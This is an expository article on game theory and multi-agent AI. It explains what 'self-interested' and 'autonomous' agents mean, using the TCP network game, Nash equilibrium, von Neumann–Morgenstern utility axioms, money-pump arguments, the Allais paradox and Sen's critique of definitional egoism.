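# Self-interested and cooperative agents: what game theory and multi-agent AI mean by an agent and its autonomy

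## Agents, games and payoffs: the basic ideas

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision-makers each choose what to do, and the result for each depends on what the others choose. Economists were the first to use it heavily. Political scientists, biologists, psychologists and linguists later adopted it, as did computer scientists, especially those working on multi-agent artificial intelligence (AI). Multi-agent AI deals with systems in which several programs or robots act in the same environment, such as trading programs in an online market.

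Both fields call the decision-makers agents and describe them with two adjectives that can mislead a newcomer, "autonomous" and "self-interested". The second probably causes more trouble, because in ordinary English it is so close to "selfish". *Multiagent Systems*, a graduate textbook (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), applies it to any agent that acts on its own view of which states of the world are good, and that view may include good things happening to others. A volunteer who wants only that a stranger gets fed is self-interested in this sense, and so is a thief. The term puts very few limits on what an agent wants, and explaining its purpose requires some formal concepts first.

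### Agents and policies

An agent, in the basic sense, is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draw this as a loop in which the agent receives percepts from the environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. In *2.1 Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, an agent is anything that acts in an environment, such as a person, a dog, a corporation, a worm or a lamp. Whether a lamp counts as an agent is part of a long dispute, but the mathematics of games doesn't require settling it.

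What an agent does at a given moment depends on its prior knowledge, current observations, past experience, goals or preferences, and the actions it can carry out, according to *1.3 Agents Situated in Environments* in the same textbook. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, or into a probability for each available action. A thermostat's policy fits on one line (heating on below 19 degrees, off above 21). A chess program's policy is the same kind of rule, though it may take millions of learned numbers to write down. Game theorists usually say "strategy" where AI researchers say "policy".

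### What makes a situation a game

An agent on its own faces a decision problem. The world may be unpredictable, but it has no aims. Poole and Mackworth, in *14.1 Multiagent Framework*, treat nature as a special agent that has no preferences and just acts, perhaps at random. When there is a second agent with preferences, the best choice for each depends on what the other chooses, and both are reasoning about the same problem.

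In its simplest form, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions open to each player, and a payoff function for each player. The payoff function assigns a number to every outcome, which is a combination of one action per player. Each player tries to maximize its own payoff, or its average payoff when chance plays a part. Everyone chooses once, without seeing what the others choose. Game theorists call this the normal form. Richer forms add time, chance and private information, and most of them reduce to a much larger game in normal form.

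### The network game

Shoham and Leyton-Brown introduce the subject with an example in which two colleagues are the only people using the internet. Their computers send data in packets under a set of rules called TCP. When they send data faster than the network can carry it, a correct TCP program slows down until the congestion clears, while a defective one keeps sending. Each user chooses between the correct version (C) and the defective one (D).

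If both choose C, the average delay is 1 millisecond (ms) each. If both choose D, it is 3 ms each, because the router has extra work to do. If one chooses D and the other C, the user of the defective version has no delay at all and the other waits 4 ms. Since delay is bad, the payoff is the delay with a minus sign in front. Game theorists write all this in a payoff matrix, with User 1's payoff first in each cell:

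| | User 2: C | User 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1: C** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **User 1: D** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

The payoffs in the matrix include only each user's own delay, on the assumption that neither minds how long the other waits. Game theory does not require this assumption about the two users, and dropping it would change the payoffs.

If User 2 chooses C, User 1 gets −1 from C and 0 from D. If User 2 chooses D, User 1 gets −4 from C and −3 from D. D is better by 1 in both cases. If *p* is the probability that User 2 chooses C, the expected payoff of C is −*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 4, and the expected payoff of D is −3(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 3. The gap is 1 for every value of *p*, so User 1 does not need to guess what User 2 will do. D is a dominant action, meaning that it does better than the alternatives whatever the other players do.

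User 2 faces the same numbers and reaches the same conclusion, so both choose D and wait 3 ms. If both had chosen C, each would have waited 1 ms.

Both users have done the arithmetic correctly. Switching from C to D cuts a user's own delay by 1 ms but adds 3 ms to the other's, whichever version the other is running (the other's delay goes from 1 to 4 ms, or from 0 to 3 ms). The switcher's own payoffs don't include those 3 ms. When both switch, each saves 1 ms and loses 3 ms, so both end up 2 ms worse off.

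In economics, one outcome Pareto-dominates another if at least one player is better off in it and nobody is worse off. The outcome where both players choose C Pareto-dominates the one where both choose D. None of the other three outcomes is Pareto-dominated, because moving from any of them to another makes somebody worse off. So when each player picks their own best action, they reach the only one of the four outcomes that they would both agree to leave.

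### Equilibrium

They will not leave it separately, though. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Checking the network game takes a minute:

- Both on C: either user gains 1 by switching to D, so this is no equilibrium.
- One on C, the other on D: the user on C gains 1 by switching to D, so neither of these two cells is an equilibrium.
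- Both on D: a user who switches to C goes from −3 to −4. Nobody gains by switching, and this is the equilibrium.

The definition covers only changes that one user makes alone. Moving back to C together would help both users, but joint moves don't count, so calling an outcome an equilibrium means only that it is stable.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown say that talking first would not help perfectly rational users. A promise to choose C does not change the payoffs. Playing a fixed, known number of rounds does not help either. The last round is an ordinary single game, so both users will defect in it whatever happened before. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the round before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the rounds go on forever, or nobody knows when they will stop, users may settle on C, because defecting now can lose them the other's cooperation later.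 *On incremental deployability* (2018) reaches a similar result with bandwidth in place of delay. A single defector leaves the link split 90 units to 10, while two defectors cause a congestion collapse and get 15 units each. Defection by both is the only equilibrium of the single game, and the cooperative equilibrium requires an infinite horizon.

The two-user game is useful because it is small enough to work through by hand, but it should not be read as a forecast of how real networks behave, which is less stark. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues examined the conventional view that the internet stays stable only because senders behave responsibly. They analysed a "TCP Game" in which each flow of data adjusts its congestion control to get as much through as it can. In *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong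 (2022) studied two congestion-control algorithms in real use, CUBIC and BBR. They predicted a stable mixture of the two that is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no flow would get better performance by switching. Neither algorithm is therefore like D, the choice that wins whatever everyone else is running.

The network game is also a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous game in the field. In the original story, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms, each suspect can confess or deny, and the payoffs are jail terms written as negative numbers. Let *c* be the payoff of a lone defector, *a* that of each player when both cooperate, *d* that of each when both defect, and *b* that of a lone cooperator. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*, and here 0 > −1 > −3 > −4. The argument depends only on this order, so it would still hold if −4 were replaced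 with −5 or if 100 were added to every payoff. Some authors also require *a* to exceed the average of *b* and *c*, so that mutual cooperation gives the highest total. The network game meets this condition too, since *a* is −1 and the average is −2.

### From common payoffs to pure conflict

In some games the players' interests agree completely. Suppose two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each has to choose left or right. If they choose the same side, both get 1; otherwise both get 0. This is a common-payoff game, one in which all agents get the same utility from every outcome. ("Utility" is the general name for the number an agent tries to raise through its choices.) The drivers can still crash, because "both left" and "both right" are equally good equilibria and a driver can't tell from the payoffs which one the other has in mind. If each chooses by tossing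 a coin, they collide half the time.

Zero-sum games are at the opposite end, since one player's gain is always the other's loss. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 takes both coins if they match, and Player 2 takes both if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because whoever lost would rather have shown the other side. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with even odds.

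Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the network game, for example, both users prefer mutual C to mutual D, but each would most like to be the only defector. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to see a film together but disagrees about which. Each gets 2 if they see their own favourite together, 1 if they see the other's favourite together, and 0 if they go separately. Poole and Mackworth give the everyday example of two neighbouring shop owners who both want a clean street, compete for customers, and may not care about the details of each other's stores.

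It is possible to measure the mixture in a two-player game. Kalai and Kalai observed in 2009 that every such game splits in exactly one way into a common-payoff game plus a zero-sum game, a result that *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) puts to use in comparing theories of cooperative play. The shared part of each cell is the average of the two payoffs, and the competitive part is whatever remains. For the network game this gives:

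| User 1, User 2 | Payoffs | Shared part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| C, D | −4, 0 | −2, −2 | −2, +2 |
| D, C | 0, −4 | −2, −2 | +2, −2 |
| D, D | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 0, 0 |

When User 1 moves from C to D, the shared part falls by 1 and User 1's competitive part rises by 2, for a net gain of 1. The incentive to defect therefore comes entirely from the competitive part. If the payoffs consisted only of the shared part, C would be the dominant action. The competitive part is zero in every cell of the driving game, while in Matching Pennies the shared part is zero in every cell.

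Averaging two payoffs only makes sense if they are in the same units, as they are when both are measured in milliseconds. Utilities generally have no common unit, because multiplying all of one player's numbers by ten changes neither that player's preferences nor the equilibria. Some common definitions run into the same problem. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of test games for AI models that handle both images and text, defines a game as mixed-motive if its rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum. Under this definition, multiplying one driver's payoffs by ten makes the driving game mixed-motive, although the drivers still agree about everything. Dafoe and colleagues use a definition that seems closer to what people mean in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), where agents have pure common interest when any increase in one agent's payoff goes with an increase in the others', whatever the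 size of the numbers.

They also argue that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives two of them a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. Yet many of the best-known successes of multi-agent AI came in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations to multi-agent work and found that about 10–15% of those from machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on pure-conflict games, compared with 2% of those from economics papers and 4% of those from other multi-agent papers. This may be partly because two-player zero-sum games are unusually easy to solve by computer. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) still describes mixed-motive games as less systematically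 covered by benchmarks than games of pure conflict or pure common interest.

### What counts as a multiagent system

Shoham and Leyton-Brown decline to define "multiagent system" precisely, "somewhat strangely", as they admit, for a book that aims at rigour. Earlier definitions contradict one another, and even a single agent has proved hard to define. They loosely describe a multiagent system as one that contains several autonomous entities with diverging information, diverging interests, or both.

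One way to tell the two kinds of divergence apart is to ask whether an honest message would solve the problem. It would in the driving game, where the drivers lack only information and one of them can supply it by calling out "left". In the network game, User 1 would still choose D even if they knew for certain what User 2 was about to do.

Larger systems show the same split. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a network of small sensors that monitor temperature and humidity in an office. Each must pick a radio frequency so that no two sensors with overlapping coverage use the same one. The sensors share one goal, and the problem is hard only because each communicates with its neighbours and none has a view of the whole network. A program that bids for goods in online auctions on its owner's behalf faces both difficulties, because rival bidders want the same goods and have information it lacks.

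When agents' interests diverge, the outcome depends on what each agent wants and whether its wants can include another agent's good. When their information diverges, the outcome depends on how well each agent can predict the others. The formula's remaining term, "autonomous", is not explained.

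## What self-interested means: from preferences to a utility function

A self-interested agent, in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's sense, has its own view of which states of the world it likes, whoever benefits from them, and acts to bring those states about. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the same definition in their lecture slides, *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, and add that such an agent has a utility function and acts to maximize its expected utility.

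That is a large addition, because it isn't obvious that an arbitrary agent's likes and dislikes can be described by a utility function. Such a function gives every outcome a number so that the agent's choices maximize the expected number. We start with an example that assumes these numbers exist.

### Alice's evening

In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example, Alice can go to a club, go to the cinema or watch a video at home. On her own, she would get a utility of 100 from the club and 50 from either the cinema or staying in. But Bob, her nemesis, and Carol, her friend, each spend every evening at either the club or the cinema. Bob is at the club 60% of the time and Carol 25%. Bob lowers Alice's utility by 90 at the club, where he pesters her, and by 40 at the cinema, where she can try to ignore him. Carol's company multiplies Alice's utility by 1.5, after any reduction for Bob.

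Alice doesn't know where either of them will be tonight, so she has four cases to consider. If Bob and Carol choose independently, the probability of each case is the product of two probabilities:

| Bob, Carol | Probability | Alice at the club | Alice at the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club, club | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | (100 − 90) × 1.5 = 15 | 50 |
| Club, cinema | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 100 − 90 = 10 | 50 × 1.5 = 75 |
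| Cinema, club | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 100 × 1.5 = 150 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Cinema, cinema | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 100 | (50 − 40) × 1.5 = 15 |

The expected utility of each option is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

- Club: 0.15 × 15 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.10 × 150 + 0.30 × 100 = 2.25 + 4.5 + 15 + 30 = 51.75
- Cinema: 0.15 × 50 + 0.45 × 75 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.30 × 15 = 7.5 + 33.75 + 1 + 4.5 = 46.75
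- Home: 50 in every case

Alice goes to the club, although Bob is usually there and Carol usually isn't. She might have stayed in if she had held different beliefs about their habits. Her utility depends on how their company affects her evening, not on how Bob or Carol fares.

The club wins on average because of two good cases with a combined probability of 40%, even though there is a 60% chance that Bob is there and Alice gets 15 or less when she could have had 50 at home. One might reasonably ask why the average should decide the matter, rather than the spread of possible results or the chance of a bad night, and why a single number can sum up an evening at all. Jackson and colleagues raise both questions and conclude that the existence of a utility function is a substantive claim that needs an argument.

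### The axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard argument in 1944. They started from preferences, which are only comparisons between options, and derived numerical utilities from them. The options include lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. An outcome may itself be a lottery. Alice's trip to the club is a lottery with four outcomes.

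Shoham and Leyton-Brown list six axioms, or conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and *y* at least as much as *z*, likes *x* at least as much as *z*.
- Substitutability: if the agent is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind which of them serves as a prize in a lottery, so long as the rest of the lottery stays the same.
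- Decomposability: only the final probabilities matter. Winning a prize by calling two coin tosses in a row is exactly as good as winning it in a single draw with a one-in-four chance. Another name for this is the "no fun in gambling" axiom.
- Monotonicity: of two lotteries over the same two prizes, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the better prize.
- Continuity: if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, there is some lottery between *x* and *z* that is exactly as good as *y*.

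Other presentations organize the axioms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has four main axioms and treats decomposability as a background technical assumption. One of them, independence, takes the place of both substitutability and monotonicity. It requires that an agent that prefers one option to another keep that preference when the same third option is mixed into both with the same probability.

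Continuity can look false when the stakes are very high. Many people think $10 isn't worth any risk of death, however small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

### The money pump

The best-known defence of transitivity is that an agent with intransitive preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a story from 1955 in which a dean has three contracts for a candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because the difference in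 pay between those two is large.

The candidate starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The candidate wanted every trade, but now has contract A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

This version has a hole in it, as Gustafsson points out. A candidate who knows the whole sequence in advance can see that accepting B will lead to paying for A. Since the candidate prefers C to A, the sensible plan is to stop at C. So Gustafsson uses a different sequence. Suppose the dean announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the meeting:

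1. Pay $20 and keep contract A.
2. Failing that, swap A for B.
3. Failing that, swap A for C.

A candidate with foresight reasons backwards. At the third offer the candidate would take C, because C is better than A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with $20 less. If A is worth over $20 more than B to the candidate, the candidate pays, even though refusing all three offers would have left the candidate with A for free.

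Both versions work against cycles of strict preference, but transitivity also rules out milder patterns. Someone who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. Gustafsson responds by making one of the options slightly worse, which breaks the ties and turns the pattern into a cycle.

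Some people deny that intransitive preferences are a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares three cars in pairs. Speed stands out in the first comparison, safety in the second, and beauty in the third. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others argue that such a buyer's preferences need not be transitive. John Broome replies that if the comparison really changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of the option should include that change, which makes the preferences transitive again. This reply keeps the axiom but makes violations harder to identify, since redescribing the options can explain many of them away.

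### From preferences to numbers

Once an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can use lotteries to measure how strong they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can't tell from this order alone whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam.

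Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to a lottery with an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff. We raise the chance of Cardiff, and if the traveller then prefers the lottery, we lower it. Each answer narrows the range of chances at which the traveller could be indifferent. If the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, then the utility of Bangkok is 3/4.

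The general construction is the same. Call the best outcome *b* and the worst *w*. The utility of any outcome *x*, written *u*(*x*), is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between getting *x* for certain and a lottery that gives *b* with probability *p* and *w* otherwise. By monotonicity, the lottery gets better as *p* rises, so there is at most one such *p*, and continuity guarantees that there is one.

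According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility function *u* such that *u*(*x*) is at least as large as *u*(*y*) exactly when the agent likes *x* at least as much as *y*. The utility of a lottery is its expected utility, so a lottery that gives *x*₁ with probability *p*₁, *x*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on has the utility *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … Conversely, any agent that maximizes the expected value of some function satisfies the axioms.

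The first property holds because the agent is indifferent between each outcome and a lottery over *b* and *w* in which the chance of *b* is the outcome's utility. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of *b* by monotonicity, so by transitivity it must rank the outcomes in the same order as their lotteries.

A lottery over the three holidays shows how the second property works. It gives a 50% chance of Bangkok, a 30% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. By substitutability, the traveller doesn't mind if we replace Bangkok with the lottery that has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, which leaves Cardiff and Amsterdam as the only possible destinations. By decomposability, only the total chance of Cardiff matters, and that is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.675. So the utility of the original lottery is 0.675, which is also the average of the three utilities weighted by their probabilities.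 The averaging rule that looked arbitrary in Alice's case follows from the way we measured the utilities.

Alice's utilities therefore describe her preferences over lotteries. Her best possible result is 150, for the club with Carol and without Bob, and her worst is 10. Staying home with a video, at 50, lies (50 − 10)/(150 − 10) = 2/7 of the way up. If her utilities are right, she would be indifferent between staying home and a lottery with a 2/7 chance of her best night and a 5/7 chance of her worst. If she would demand better odds than that before going out, then 50 was too low a number for staying home, and going to the club may not be her best choice.

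An agent doesn't need to have these numbers in its head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), some decision theorists think that utility measures something real, such as the strength of a desire, while others treat it as a convenient way to represent preferences. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe the numbers as measures of happiness, but the theorem requires only that the agent's preferences be consistent.

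### Preferences with gaps

The construction requires the agent to have an exact point of indifference, which makes completeness hard to believe. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of the theory for agents that cannot compare every pair of options. In Aumann's example, as Gustafsson recounts it, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. The preference must change somewhere in between, but there may be no exact probability at which the person is indifferent, only a range in which the person has no view on how the two compare.

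Having no view about which of two options is better is different from being indifferent between them. Slightly improving one option helps tell the two apart. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a small bonus. A person torn between a career in the military and a career as a priest will probably still be torn after the army offers a slightly higher salary.

If "prefers" just means "would choose", every agent has complete preferences, because it will end up doing something. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and a person can choose without having made that judgement. Many of them require only that it be possible to fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other rules.

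Gustafsson defends completeness with another money pump. Suppose an agent cannot rank an orange against either an apple or an apple minus a penny. The agent might swap the apple for the orange and later swap the orange for the apple minus a penny, and neither swap would go against its preferences. It could also refuse to trade, so this scheme doesn't force a loss. Gustafsson builds a longer scheme that does, but it needs about ten assumptions. One is that an agent should consider only the options still open to it. Another is that if a small penalty on the apple leaves the agent undecided, so does some small penalty on the orange. Someone who doubts completeness could easily doubt one of these assumptions too.

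The mathematical reply, which gives up completeness but keeps most of the rest, seems more useful. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that under the other standard axioms, and a technical condition on the set of prizes, a set of utility functions can represent an agent's preferences. The agent prefers one option to another when every function rates it at least as high and at least one rates it higher. If some functions rate the first option higher and others the second, the agent doesn't rank the two. Aumann's earlier approach used a single function that gives a higher number to any option the agent prefers, although a higher number doesn't always indicate a preference. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reported that one of its theorems was false as stated and gave stronger conditions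 under which it holds.

When an agent has several utility functions, "maximize expected utility" no longer specifies a single rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the functions to members of a committee. Suppose one member ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z* and the other ranks them *z*, *y*, *x*. Under one rule, the agent may choose any option that some member ranks first, which excludes *y*. Under Aumann's more permissive rule, it may choose any option unless every member prefers the same alternative, which allows *y*. Such an agent still acts on its own view of which states it likes, so it fits the opening words of the textbook definition, but a payoff matrix with one number per player in each cell cannot describe it.

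### The Allais paradox

Independence faces a different kind of trouble, because many people break it and see nothing wrong with doing so. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard example in the early 1950s. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random, and the ticket determines the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
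|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 because Lottery 2 guarantees $2,400, while Lottery 1 carries a small risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people prefer Lottery 3 to Lottery 4 because they will probably get nothing with either, and a slightly higher risk seems worth the extra $100.

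No utility function produces this pair of preferences. Set *u*($0) at 0. Preferring Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 then requires

*u*($2,400) > 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.66*u*($2,400),

which simplifies to 0.34*u*($2,400) > 0.33*u*($2,500). Preferring Lottery 3 to Lottery 4 requires 0.33*u*($2,500) > 0.34*u*($2,400), the exact opposite. The table shows why. Within each pair, both lotteries pay the same on tickets 35–100, so under independence that column should not affect the choice. Without it, Lottery 1 is identical to Lottery 3 and Lottery 2 to Lottery 4.

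One way to defend the theory is to describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 brings regret, and "$0 with regret" is a worse outcome than plain $0. With that change, the two choices no longer contradict each other. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if any difference in circumstances can make a new outcome, the axioms may rule out nothing. Broome's defence of transitivity carries the same risk.

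A more radical response is to change the rule for combining utilities. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, the agent starts with the utility of the worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting at least that improvement. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability.

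Suppose that utility equals dollars and *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.2. Lottery 1 offers a 99% chance of at least $2,400 and a 33% chance of $100 more. Its value is about 0.988 × 2,400 + 0.264 × 100, or 2,398, which is just below the 2,400 of Lottery 2. Lotteries 3 and 4 have values of about 661 and 658. The agent therefore prefers Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 and Lottery 3 to Lottery 4, which is the pattern Allais described.

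Critics object that agents who follow the new rule may make plans they later want to abandon, and will sometimes turn down free information. These objections are a reason to keep independence as a standard of rationality, but there is little reason to treat it as a description of how people choose. An agent with Allais's preferences, like an agent with gaps in its preferences, has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, but it still fits the short definition of self-interest because it acts on its own view of what is good.

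### What the numbers do and don't mean

An agent's utility from a sum of money can differ from the sum itself. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare a sure 999,999 with an even chance of two million or nothing. If the units are utility, the agent must take the gamble, because its expected value is a million. If the units are dollars, most people would take the sure payment, and the theory allows for this. For example, if a person's utility is the square root of their winnings, the sure payment gives a utility of about 1,000, while the gamble gives an expected utility of half of 1,414, or 707. This person would trade the gamble for any sure sum above $500,000.

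This kind of curved utility function is the theory's only way to express caution about money, and it doesn't always work well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin about someone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even bet to lose $100 or win $110. Though this may seem like ordinary prudence, it implies that the same person must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large.

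The zero point and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. We could have given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 instead of 0 and 1, and Bangkok would then have been 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive constant and adding any constant gives an equally good utility function, just as Fahrenheit serves as well as Celsius. Because the ratio of two utilities changes with the scale, it makes no sense to call Cardiff five times as good as Amsterdam. But we can say that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, since that ratio is the same on every scale.

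Since each agent's scale is arbitrary, the theory gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. Suppose Ann and Ben both rate Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1, and there is one trip to Cardiff and one to Bangkok to share between them. The total utility is 1.75 whoever gets Cardiff. If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, which changes none of his preferences, the total becomes 10.75 if Ben goes to Cardiff and 8.5 if Ann does. This difference comes entirely from our choice of units, so it gives us no reason to favour Ben. Even with identical ratings, Ann might love Cardiff while Ben merely dislikes it less than the other two cities.

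To add or compare utilities across agents, a theorist needs a further assumption, for example that everyone's best outcome counts as 1 and everyone's worst as 0. The theorist can't test this assumption by observing the agents' choices. Equilibrium and Pareto dominance don't require such an assumption, because they depend only on comparisons among each player's own payoffs.

The axioms also don't restrict whose welfare an agent values. They require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, and an outcome can be any state of the world. For example, a volunteer has a single meal that she can eat, give to a stranger or leave to spoil. She would most like the stranger to have it, and she is indifferent between eating it herself and a lottery with a 60% chance that the stranger eats it and a 40% chance that it spoils. Her utilities are 1 for the stranger eating it, 0.6 for eating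 it herself and 0 for waste. A thief in her place might assign 1 to eating the meal himself and 0 to both other outcomes. Both the volunteer and the thief have valid utility functions and maximize them.

So the volunteer who maximizes "her own utility" isn't necessarily seeking her own satisfaction. The utility is hers only because it represents her ranking. This definition is broad but not empty, since the axioms exclude some agents, including some generous ones. If the volunteer preferred giving to a food bank over a shelter, the shelter over a clinic, and the clinic over the food bank, a middleman could charge her a fee for every switch, just as the dean charged the candidate.

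## Self-interest and selfishness: is the technical meaning empty?

If the volunteer who gives her meal away and the thief who eats it are both self-interested, it is fair to ask whether the word means anything. Part of the problem is that "people are self-interested" can mean at least four different things, and people often switch between them when they argue about it.

Suppose a nurse reads that a stranger's house has burned down. She posts $500 in cash to the stranger, without a name, and never tells anyone. Her gift bears on the four claims quite differently:

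| Claim | What it amounts to | Does the gift contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological egoism | People ultimately want only their own good | Yes, if she gave for the stranger's sake |
| Rational egoism | People ought to pursue only their own good | No, but it implies that she acted irrationally |
| Non-tuism | People making a deal ignore each other's good within that deal | No, because a gift is not a deal |
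| Self-interest in the technical sense | People's choices fit a single consistent ranking | No, because one choice cannot conflict with itself |

A psychological egoist will answer that the nurse gave in order to feel good or to relieve guilt. Perhaps she did, but feeling good afterwards doesn't show that this was her motive. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, distinguishes helping in order to feel better from wanting someone else to be better off and feeling better as an unintended result. Only the first supports egoism. One could ask the nurse whether she would have been just as happy with a pill that made her falsely believe she had sent the money.

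The least familiar of the four is non-tuism, a word the economist Philip Wicksteed coined from the Latin *tu*, "you". A non-tuist bargainer may act for anyone's benefit except the other party's. The nurse might have raised the $500 this way, by selling her car and haggling with a buyer whose needs she ignored. The payoffs in the network game rest on a similar assumption, since neither user minds how long the other waits, though both may be generous in the rest of their lives. The philosopher Ann Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, uses the term more broadly, for agents who take no interest in anyone else's interests, and the nurse's gift does contradict non-tuism in that sense.

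### The charge of emptiness

An egoist who can't find a selfish motive can still argue that the nurse must have preferred giving because she chose it, and that getting what one prefers is in one's interest. The trouble is that this argument works for every possible act.

The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, calls it "definitional egoism". He begins with Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth thought actual people were mostly "impure" egoists, but that the principle was close enough to the truth in war and trade. His view is therefore nearer to non-tuism than to psychological egoism. Later economists made the principle true of everybody through their definition of utility. If a person takes *x* and leaves *y*, they say the person has revealed a preference for *x* and give *x* the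 higher utility. Anyone whose choices are consistent then maximizes their own utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant".

The idea is old, and Joseph Butler was already preaching against it in the 1720s. Economists are also not the only people who treat choice as the way to find out what somebody thinks. Sen recalls an English literature examination at Calcutta University in which candidates had to compare Hermia and Helena, from *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, and say whom they would choose.

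Sen makes two complaints. One is that the explanation is circular, because economists explain behaviour by preferences and then define preferences by behaviour. The other is that a consistent set of choices does not show whether the person choosing is an egoist. Neither complaint implies that the theory has no content, and Sen concedes that it has some, because people can fail to be consistent.

Sen doubted, though, that anyone could easily detect inconsistent choices. Someone who eats fish on Monday and chicken on Tuesday may like variety. If the choices are a year apart, the person's tastes may have changed. Sen thought that a poll of economists would find some who believed the theory unfalsifiable, some who believed it falsifiable but so far unfalsified, and some who believed it plainly false.

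### Description or explanation

Revealed-preference theorists, among them the game theorist Ken Binmore, answer the charge of circularity by giving up the claim that utility explains choices. They hold that a utility function describes consistent choices but doesn't cause them. In their view, sending the money has the higher utility for the nurse because she chooses to send it. The theory is still useful because an economist can use some choices to predict others. Once a traveller's answers have fixed the utility of Bangkok at 3/4, the economist can use that number to predict what the traveller will do when offered any lottery that includes Bangkok.

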